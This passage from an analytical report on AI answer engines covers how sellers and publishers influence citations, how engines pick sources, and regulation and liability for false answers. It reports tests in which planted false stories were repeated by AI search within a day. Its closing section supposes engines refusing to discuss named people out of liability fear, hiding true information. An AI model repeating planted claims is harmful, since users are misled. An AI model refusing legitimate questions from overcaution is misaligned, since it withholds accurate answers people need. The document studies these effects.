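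One method added statistics to product descriptions, and its instructions allowed hypothetical data. An automated checker found unsupported numbers in all 80 of the resulting descriptions, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". On ChatGPT, products with these descriptions had an average rank of 3.2, compared with 5.3 for the originals. Invented numbers can therefore improve a product's rank, but sellers may not need them. Another method, E-GEO, reached an average rank of 3.0, and the checker flagged only two of its 80 descriptions.

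### Directness matters more than a confident tone

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested which of two conflicting passages a model's answer would agree with. They used disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with one passage supporting "yes" and another supporting "no". Adding a line that stated which question a passage was about made the model's answer agree with that passage more often. Scientific references and a more confident tone had little effect or made the passage less persuasive.

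Current engines may do better than these models, which date from 2023 and had to answer yes or no. The researchers also left out who had published each passage, so the models couldn't give a health agency more weight than a shop.

In the rewriting studies, too, neither Aggarwal and colleagues nor Puerto and colleagues found a significant improvement from making a page sound more authoritative. So there is little evidence that engines prefer pages that sound certain. They do seem to favour pages that address the question directly, which can still put a careful writer at a disadvantage if the honest answer takes several paragraphs.

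### Which sites the engines choose

*The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) compared AI Overviews with ordinary results using 2.8 million search results from 243 countries. The overviews linked more often to the 1,000 most visited sites and less often to obscure ones. They also cited fewer highly credible sources. However, the credibility ratings covered only about a fifth of the sites, and the study combined the "medium" and "low" categories.

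Xu and colleagues found the opposite for credibility. On their finer scale, the sites that overviews cited were more credible than those on the first page of results. Their study also used different searches, collected later, so Google may have improved or the two studies may have measured different things. We can't yet say that overviews generally choose worse sources than ordinary search.

Overviews cite different pages from those that rank highest in ordinary search results. In *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025), fewer than half of the links in overviews were among the top ten ordinary results, and fewer than 60 percent were among the top 100. A page outside the top ten may still be the best source for one detail. But in the health audit by Agnoli and colleagues, overviews cited more commercial health publishers and fewer academic and government sites than ordinary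 results did.

Engines may also draw on the same few sources when a subject is obscure. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found this for comparisons of little-known products and organisations. When they do, asking a second engine is a poor way to check the first.

Some findings are less reassuring once we consider how the cited sites earn money. In one US comparison in *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025), companies' own pages made up 18 percent of the sources in AI search, compared with 40 percent in Google's results. The remaining AI sources were third-party pages, such as reviews. But a third-party review can still earn a commission on every sale, as many did in Bevendorff and colleagues' study.

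An engine may also have a stake in the sites it cites. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found that Baidu's Chinese-language AI answers relied heavily on Baidu's own sites, including its encyclopedia and its question-and-answer service. Google could similarly gain from citing YouTube, which it owns. Pagadala (2026) reports in *User First Intelligence* that video and community sites received a median of 21 percent of citations in Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, compared with less than 10 percent on ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and the Gemini app. These figures cover answers about large companies and combine YouTube with sites that Google doesn't own, so they don't show that Google favours itself.

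### Made-up claims that engines repeated

*The AI Slop Loop*, by the search consultant who writes as lilyraynyc, describes how Perplexity reported a Google ranking update in 2025 that never happened. Both of its citations led to AI-written posts on marketing agencies' blogs. Months later, ChatGPT, AI Overviews and AI Mode were still explaining the update's effects. The consultant thinks automated sites copied the story from one another until it appeared on enough pages to look established.

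In January 2026, lilyraynyc tested how easily this could happen by publishing an invented story about another update. AI Overviews repeated it within a day and connected a made-up detail about pizza to Google's real trouble with pizza questions in 2024. ChatGPT also repeated the story, but with a note that it didn't match Google's official announcements.

The BBC journalist Thomas Germain ran a similar test by claiming on a personal site with few visitors that he was the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Google's AI Overviews, its Gemini app and ChatGPT repeated the claim within a day. Claude didn't, but a single claim is too little evidence to rank the engines.

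Google replied that such errors occur in "data voids", where little information exists, and that very few people would search for this one. That is a fair response to the hot dog example, but many product questions are also obscure (Bevendorff and colleagues' list included "best anvils"), and a company that publishes the only page about its own product can use the data void to sell it.

On well-covered subjects, one false post probably wouldn't change the answer, but a large number might. NewsGuard's Isis Blachez told Fast Company Middle East that the pro-Kremlin Pravda network had succeeded by publishing nearly the same text on many sites.

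### How the engines respond

There is little public evidence on the engines' defences, and much of it predates the models in use in December 2026. The simplest defence is to show no answer, as Microsoft did with Bing after NPR's test. Google told the BBC it was working to stop overviews from appearing in data voids.

An engine can also rely on a set of trusted sources. In spring 2026, lilyraynyc asked ChatGPT's most capable paid model about a real Google update and saw it limit some searches to known specialists' pages. The free model was less thorough. This fits the earlier calculation that a company has more reason to check answers for subscribers, but it is one person's observation of models that OpenAI has since replaced. Relying on known sources would also make it harder for a small site with good information to appear in answers.

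Checking the claims themselves would be fairer to small sites. When Kong and colleagues moved every product with a flagged description below the others, inventing statistics no longer put any product in first place. Their checker could compare each number with the product's specifications, but most web pages have no such record to check against.

### How to check a set of citations

Suppose an answer claims that a certain vacuum removes 90 percent of the algae from a green pool, and cites five pages. An auditor might find the following.

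| Cited page | Owner | Profits from a sale? | Basis for the 90 percent claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product page | Vacuum maker | Yes | The maker's test |
| List of the best vacuums | Review site | Yes, by commission | The maker's test |
| Blog post | Pool shop | Yes | The maker's test |
| Magazine review | Publisher | Yes, by commission | The magazine's own test |
| Guide to green water | Health department | No | None (covers only chlorine) |

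Four pages support the claim, but they rely on only two tests, one of them run by the vacuum's maker. The only page whose publisher has no financial interest doesn't mention the vacuum.

The auditor should check which company owns each cited site, since one publisher may run several sites that appear independent. The auditor should also note when the owner is the engine's parent company.

**Does the page sell what it recommends?** Shop buttons are easy to see, but affiliate links often aren't. Bevendorff and colleagues found them by checking each link against the patterns used by nine large affiliate networks. A page with a financial interest can still be accurate. A vacuum maker's manual may be the best source on how to change the filter, but it is a much weaker source on whether to buy the vacuum.

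**Are the sources independent?** The auditor can search for a distinctive figure or phrase and trace it to the earliest page. If three independent pages each have a 20 percent chance of making the same mistake, the chance that all three make it is 0.8 percent, but if two of them copied the third, it is 20 percent.

To find out whether a better source was available, someone who knows the subject should name the best pages before seeing the answer. If the engine didn't cite them, the auditor can check whether they appear in ordinary search results and whether their owners block AI crawlers. If the engine couldn't read a page, its absence doesn't show that the engine selects sources poorly.

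To judge an engine rather than a single answer, the auditor also needs a baseline, because a high share of cited pages that sell what they recommend may only reflect what the web contains. If that share is 60 percent, compared with 40 percent of the relevant pages the engine could have used, the engine's selection has added 20 percentage points. The auditor could then have the same model answer again using the pages the experts chose. If the error rate fell from 14 to 9 percent, the engine's choice of sources would account for five percentage points of the original error rate.

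None of these studies directly tests whether answer engines are less likely to cite a page that states a product's limits than one that omits them. Kong and colleagues' method could test this if each brand had two pages with the same facts, but only one also stated the product's limits. With 80 brands, the page that omits the limits would have to be cited over the other in at least 50 comparisons before we could reasonably rule out chance. When an engine cites the page that states the limits, the researchers should also record whether the answer includes them, because the engine could cite that page and still leave them out.

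## Choosing a remedy and checking that it works

Publishers whose websites lose visitors to AI answers have complained to regulators and courts in North America and Europe. Most of these proceedings concern competition or payment, so a publisher could win without any answer becoming more accurate. The table lists the main proceedings, except the US search case.

| Proceeding | Stage | Subject |
|---|---|---|
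| UK publisher rules for Google | Decision, June 2026; mostly in force since 3 December | Control over content, and credit for it |
| EU competition inquiry | Investigation, opened December 2025 | Terms and payment for publishers |
| EU Digital Markets Act case | Decision, July 2026 | How Google ranks its own services |
| Chegg's suit against Google (US) | Complaint, February 2025 | Use of content and lost traffic |
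| Penske's suit against Google (US) | Complaint, September 2025 | Use of content and lost traffic |

### What Britain requires of Google

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can set rules for a company it has designated as having strategic market status, which means a lasting and powerful position in a digital market. It designated Google's search business in October 2025 and proposed the publisher rules in January 2026. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to let any website keep its pages out of AI answers while staying in the ordinary results.

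The opt-out covers both training and grounding, in which a model uses retrieved pages to write an answer. Websites can withhold whole directories now, and Google has until 3 March 2027 to let them withhold single pages. Google may not lower a site's ranking for opting out or obtain the same content elsewhere. The rules apply only to answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the website is based. But *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google will offer the controls worldwide.

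Two of the rules concern accuracy. Google must take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately. It must also explain how it ensures and measures the factual accuracy of its AI answers, but it doesn't have to publish the measurements.

The CMA originally proposed that Google should publish these figures, and its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) explains why it dropped the proposal. Google had objected that the figures were commercially sensitive. The CMA accepted that publishing them for Google alone could put it at a disadvantage, since nobody could compare them with its rivals' figures. The CMA also said it had seen no evidence that Google was less factual than comparable services.

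This statement is the closest the CMA came to a finding on accuracy, but it falls well short of one. It would be true even if every engine got a tenth of its answers wrong, or if nobody had given the CMA a good comparison.

The CMA also rejected a special complaints process for publishers whose work Google misattributes, because Google might receive complaints from a large share of several billion websites. It noted that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons already give Google useful information. But users won't use those buttons to flag false answers that they believe.

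To judge whether the rules work, the CMA plans to look at how many publishers use the controls, how much traffic they keep and whether they sign deals with Google. It may also count the links in AI answers or collect evidence on users' trust. All of these could improve without the answers becoming more accurate.

### What the European Commission has decided

The Digital Markets Act bans the largest platforms from ranking their own services above similar ones from other companies. In July 2026 the European Commission found that Google had done this in search and fined it €460 million (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The rest of the €890 million was for restrictions in Google's app store.

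The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) covers services such as shopping, flights, hotels, maps, translation and sports results. It contains no finding against AI Overviews or AI Mode. Google has proposed how to apply the decision's principles to them, and the Commission said in July that talks would continue.

*Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) explains the Commission's test, which is met when Google offers something distinct from its search engine, other companies offer something similar, and Google treats its own version better. Sports results counted as distinct partly because Google builds them mostly from licensed data instead of searching the whole web. Rijo points out that the same argument could apply to anything else Google builds mainly from licensed material. Paying publishers for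 content could therefore bring AI answers under a rule they might escape if Google kept drawing on the open web.

A ranking remedy can also affect the quality of results. When Google changed its European search pages to comply, it warned that the changes made them worse. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* that every figure behind this warning came from Google. An independent check would have people rate the old and new pages for the same searches without knowing which was which.

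The Commission's competition inquiry deals more directly with AI answers. The Commission is examining whether Google pays publishers too little or sets unfair conditions for keeping their content out of its AI summaries (Sinico, 2025, *EU opens antitrust inquiry over Google's AI search summaries*). It is also examining whether Google gives itself privileged access to content that puts rival AI developers at a disadvantage (SCL, 2025, *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes*).

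The Commission has since asked publishers about Google's new opt-out, including whether they plan to use it (The News International, *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*, 2026). Replies were due on 28 August, and *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) suggests that these replies may determine whether the Commission considers the opt-out sufficient.

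A group of independent publishers complained in June 2025, before the inquiry opened, PPC Land reports. On 29 October 2026, three months after Google launched its AI answers in France, five French publishing organisations announced another complaint. Their public statement contains no traffic figures, according to *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). The inquiry could end in binding changes or a fine of up to 10 percent of Google's worldwide revenue, but its stated scope does not require the Commission to decide how often the answers are wrong.

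### The publishers' lawsuits in the United States

Chegg, which sells homework help, and Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, each sued Google in federal court in Washington. They argue that Google uses its power over search to make websites supply material for AI answers, because a site that refuses risks disappearing from search results. An opt-out like the British one would remove much of that pressure, though it wouldn't compensate the companies for past losses.

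Penske alleged that its income from affiliate links had fallen by more than a third from its peak. This is a before-and-after comparison, so it can't separate the effect of AI Overviews from changes in ranking or in what readers buy. Chegg's losses are even harder to attribute to Google, because students had been able to get free homework help from ChatGPT for about a year and a half before AI Overviews became standard in US search.

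### Opting out while the summary stays

An opt-out gives a website control over its content, but it may not bring back readers. Agarwal and Sen argue that websites lose readers because an AI summary is on the page, whichever sites it draws on.

Suppose a pool-care site would get 100 visits from a set of searches if Google showed no overviews. At the average effect in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, overviews would cut this to about 60, including about five from links inside the overviews. If the site opted out and Google wrote much the same overviews from other pages, the site could drop to 55 visits. It might keep a few of the five if those readers found its ordinary listing instead, but it wouldn't recover the 40 it had lost to overviews.

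Sites would regain their visits if enough of them opted out to leave Google with too little material for an overview. But each site does slightly better by staying in while the others leave, so enough of them are unlikely to opt out without an agreement.

The CMA expects the opt-out to help publishers negotiate payment. How much it helps depends on whether Google can replace what they withhold. A newspaper with the only report of a council meeting has something to bargain with, while one of 50 sites that explain how to clear a green swimming pool has very little.

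Opt-outs could make answers less accurate if the most reliable sites use them most. Agarwal and Sen acknowledge this risk. Reputable news sites already block AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do, so regulators should not treat heavy use of opt-outs as a success in itself.

Page-level control will make a good experiment possible. A publisher could randomly divide its subjects into two halves, withhold the pages in one half from AI answers, and compare the two halves' total visits from Google over several months. It should divide by subject rather than by page so that Google can't use one page to give an answer the publisher has withheld on another.

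An auditor could use the same division to measure accuracy by asking questions that the publisher's pages answer well. If the error rate was 10 percent for the subjects still available to Google and 14 percent for the withheld ones, opting out would have raised the error rate by four percentage points.

### Links that readers might use

Agarwal and Sen suggest making source links much more prominent and trying page designs that lead people to the original work. The British rules require a clear way to reach the source but leave the design to Google.

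More links don't necessarily mean better sourcing. The CMA proposed that Google credit every page that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google replied that it might have to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources, and the CMA dropped the phrase as ambiguous. Google has an interest in avoiding the requirement, but its concern is reasonable, because Li and Aral found that people trust an answer more when it has links, even if one of them is useless.

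Suppose each overview has four links, and on average 3.6 of them support the text. Google then doubles the number of links to eight, but on average only 4.8 support the text. A regulator that counted links would record a large improvement, even though the average number of links that don't support the text would have risen from 0.4 to 3.2. It would be better to measure how many readers reach a page that supports the answer and how often they then notice a mistake.

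Moving the overview down the page may help websites more than adding links to it, since nearly all the lost clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment occurred when the overview was at the top. To test this, Google could randomly place the same overview either first or below the third ordinary result. It should record whether people end up with the right answer as well as what they click, because someone who skips a correct overview may land on an affiliate page written to sell a product.

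### Paying for the material

Payment could keep a website in business even if its readers never come back. Under a typical licensing deal, an AI company pays a publisher for the right to use its work. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Amazon had agreed to pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year.

Licensing favours large publishers. Agarwal and Sen argue that it could also make websites financially dependent on Google, and that it doesn't replace what a visit can lead to, such as a subscription. They suggest this dependence may explain why Reddit has hesitated to renew its own licensing deals.

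Google would have to pay between 0.2 and 0.7 cents per overview to replace the lost advertising income estimated earlier, which was roughly 90 cents to $3 per 1,000 searches. That payment would not cover lost subscriptions, and the rate would be the same for pages with little substance as for original reporting.

Paying per citation would direct money to the pages that engines use, but it would also give websites another reason to write for the retrieval system. A citation also doesn't show how much a page contributed to the answer. In *MaxShapley*, Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) propose a way to measure that contribution. They note that some engines have promised to pay their sources, but the rules are opaque and it is unclear whether payment depends on a source's relevance to the answer.

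### Dividing the money among three sources

MaxShapley builds on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint reward. Each source's share is the amount it adds to those that arrived before it, averaged over every possible order of arrival.

The method first has a language model break the answer into key points, give each point a weight, and score how well each source supports it. The value of any group of sources is then

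sum over the key points of (weight of the point × best support score in the group)

Suppose an answer about a green pool makes two equally important points, the chlorine dose and the warning never to mix chlorine with acid. The engine sets aside $6 for every 1,000 such answers, or $3 per point. The table gives invented scores for three sources and the resulting payments.

| Source | Support for the dose | Support for the warning | Payment per 1,000 answers |
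|---|---|---|---|
| Pool-care site | 1.0 | 0 | $1.95 |
| Pool shop | 0.6 | 0 | $0.75 |
| Health department | 0.3 | 1.0 | $3.30 |

For the dose, all three sources provide the first 0.3 of support, so each gets a credit of 0.1. The pool-care site and the shop both provide the next 0.3, which adds 0.15 to each. Only the pool-care site provides the last 0.4, so its total credit is 0.65, while the shop's is 0.25 and the health department's is 0.1. Multiplying by $3 gives $1.95, 75 cents and 30 cents. The health department also gets the full $3 for the warning, because no other source mentioned it.

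A simpler method would be to remove one source at a time and measure how much worse the answer got. It would pay the shop nothing, since the pool-care site already covers everything the shop says about the dose. If two sites gave identical information, neither would earn anything for it, even though the answer needed one of them.

The ordinary Shapley calculation is slow because it values every combination of sources, and ten sources have 1,024 combinations. Each combination can require a new answer and a new grade from a language model. MaxShapley needs only one score for each pairing of a source with a key point, and the rest is arithmetic. In one test, the sources it picked as relevant overlapped with human annotators' picks by 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match, and it processed 5.4 percent as much text as the full calculation.

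These tests show that the method can identify useful sources efficiently, but not that paying them would improve answers. The method rewards sources for supporting whatever the engine wrote, so if the answer gives the wrong dose, the page with the same wrong dose earns the most for that point. Patel and colleagues say users of the method can add accuracy to the scoring criteria, but the scoring model would then have to recognise the error.

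A site owner could also earn more by copying pages. If the pool-care site's owner puts the same page on a second site and the engine retrieves both, each copy earns $1.125. The owner's total rises from $1.95 to $2.25, and the shop and the health department lose the difference. An engine would need to detect copies before dividing the money, especially since automated sites already copy one another's stories.

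The total paid to publishers is a poor measure of success. A better test would offer payment to a randomly chosen half of a group of small local news sites, then compare how much original reporting the two halves produced and how accurately engines answered questions about their towns. The payments would have to last long enough for an editor to hire someone.

### Labels and separate ads

Paying sources doesn't stop advertisers from influencing answers, and existing disclosure rules address that influence only in part. European Union consumer law requires companies to clearly disclose paid ads and payments for a higher ranking in search results. In 2013 the US Federal Trade Commission told search companies to make paid results clearly distinguishable from unpaid ones, whatever form search took in future. It said that a device that reads results aloud should also disclose the advertising aloud.

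These rules suit an ad in a box better than an instruction hidden in a model's prompt. The company can label the box, but when it tells the model to favour its own products in general, there is no single sentence to label as the ad. The most useful disclosure might be a statement that the company earns money if the user follows the recommendation.

Labels also had no clear effect on people's choices in Salvi and colleagues' experiment. A regulator should therefore measure whether a label changes what people choose, because a label that people notice but ignore gives them little protection. Labels may even help the advertiser if a company can cite one as proof that its persuasion was fair.

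Keeping ads out of the answer altogether, as OpenAI says it does, relies less on the reader. The paired test with ads on and off could show whether the separation works.

Separation may move the commercial pressure elsewhere. A vacuum maker that can't buy a sentence in the answer can spend the money on web pages designed for the engine to cite. An auditor should therefore also track what share of cited pages sell the products they recommend. If mentions bought through ads fell but that share rose, users might be no better off.

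### Publishing comparable error rates

Accuracy audits help because users often can't tell when an answer is wrong. The CMA's objection to publishing Google's figures alone is a good argument for publishing every engine's. An independent auditor could ask every large engine the same new questions and publish the results together.

The CMA's present rules bind only companies it has designated, so it couldn't use them to require this of the whole industry. Outside auditors can already test the public products, but they need the companies' help to draw questions from real searches. Those searches can contain names, symptoms and other private details, so auditors would have to remove these details or work on the companies' own systems.

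Publishing the results would push companies to improve whichever number appeared in the headlines. Suppose engine A answers all 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, while engine B declines 200, gets 760 right and gets 40 wrong. B makes 60 fewer errors but gives 140 fewer correct answers. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses one, A scores 800 and B scores 720. If an error loses three points, A scores 600 and B scores 640. The auditor should publish the number of correct, wrong and declined answers so that users who weigh errors differently, such as a hospital and a quiz team, can choose different engines.

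The questions also have to stay secret until the test, and the auditor should replace them each time, or companies could train on them. Omissions need a separate score, since an engine could otherwise make fewer errors by saying less.

Publishing error rates succeeds only if the engines become more accurate on questions that are new to them. Pressure from users switching engines might not bring that about. Many people changed their minds about Bing only after Allcott and colleagues paid them to try it for two weeks, and a table of error rates is less persuasive than that experience. Hospitals, schools and other large customers may respond more, because they compare products before they buy.

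### Making companies pay for false answers

Courts have begun to rule on individual false statements by AI systems. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline refused the passenger's claim for a bereavement discount. The airline's chatbot had said passengers could apply after travelling, but the page it linked to said they couldn't. Air Canada argued that the passenger should have checked the page, but the tribunal saw no reason a customer should trust one part of the airline's website more than another.

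The Air Canada ruling made findings about the accuracy of a chatbot's answer and about a cited source that contradicted it. But the chatbot was describing the airline's own policy to a customer. A search engine that misreports someone else's policy has a different relationship with the reader, so the result may not apply to search engines.

OpenAI won a defamation case in the US state of Georgia in 2025. A journalist had received a ChatGPT response falsely stating that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement, but didn't believe it and never published it. The court ruled for OpenAI partly because ChatGPT's users were warned that it could make mistakes, and because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the claim as fact.

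This reasoning could encourage companies to put the same warning under every answer, whether it gives the boiling point of water or accuses someone of theft. Such a warning costs almost nothing and may help in court, but readers can't use it to tell which answers to doubt. A rule that gave more credit for a specific warning on a doubtful claim would do more to improve calibration.

German courts have also ruled on particular answers. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court considered a medical association's complaint that an AI Overview had misdescribed an operation. The court said a false overview could in principle be an abuse of Google's market power, but found that this one was not false when read as a whole. This is a rare competition case that depended on whether an answer was true. That same month, a Hamburg court temporarily barred xAI from repeating its chatbot Grok's claim that taxpayers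 funded the campaign group Campact.

Liability can make it worthwhile for a company to prevent errors even when few people sue. In the earlier example, avoiding an error cost 5 cents. If a successful claim costs the company $500, preventing errors saves money once more than one error in 10,000 leads to such a claim. But the errors that reach court aren't typical, because someone falsely accused of a crime has a strong reason to complain, while someone given a wrong date has probably lost nothing a court would compensate.

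Companies would therefore take most care over named people and businesses, and might refuse to discuss some of them. Refusing could prevent false accusations but also hide true ones. To measure both effects, an auditor could ask answer engines about people with well-documented convictions and people with none, before and after a country changed its law, and repeat the test in a similar country that hadn't. If false accusations fell from 4 to 1 percent but refusals to confirm real convictions rose from 5 to 30 percent, much of the gain in accuracy would have come from refusing to answer.
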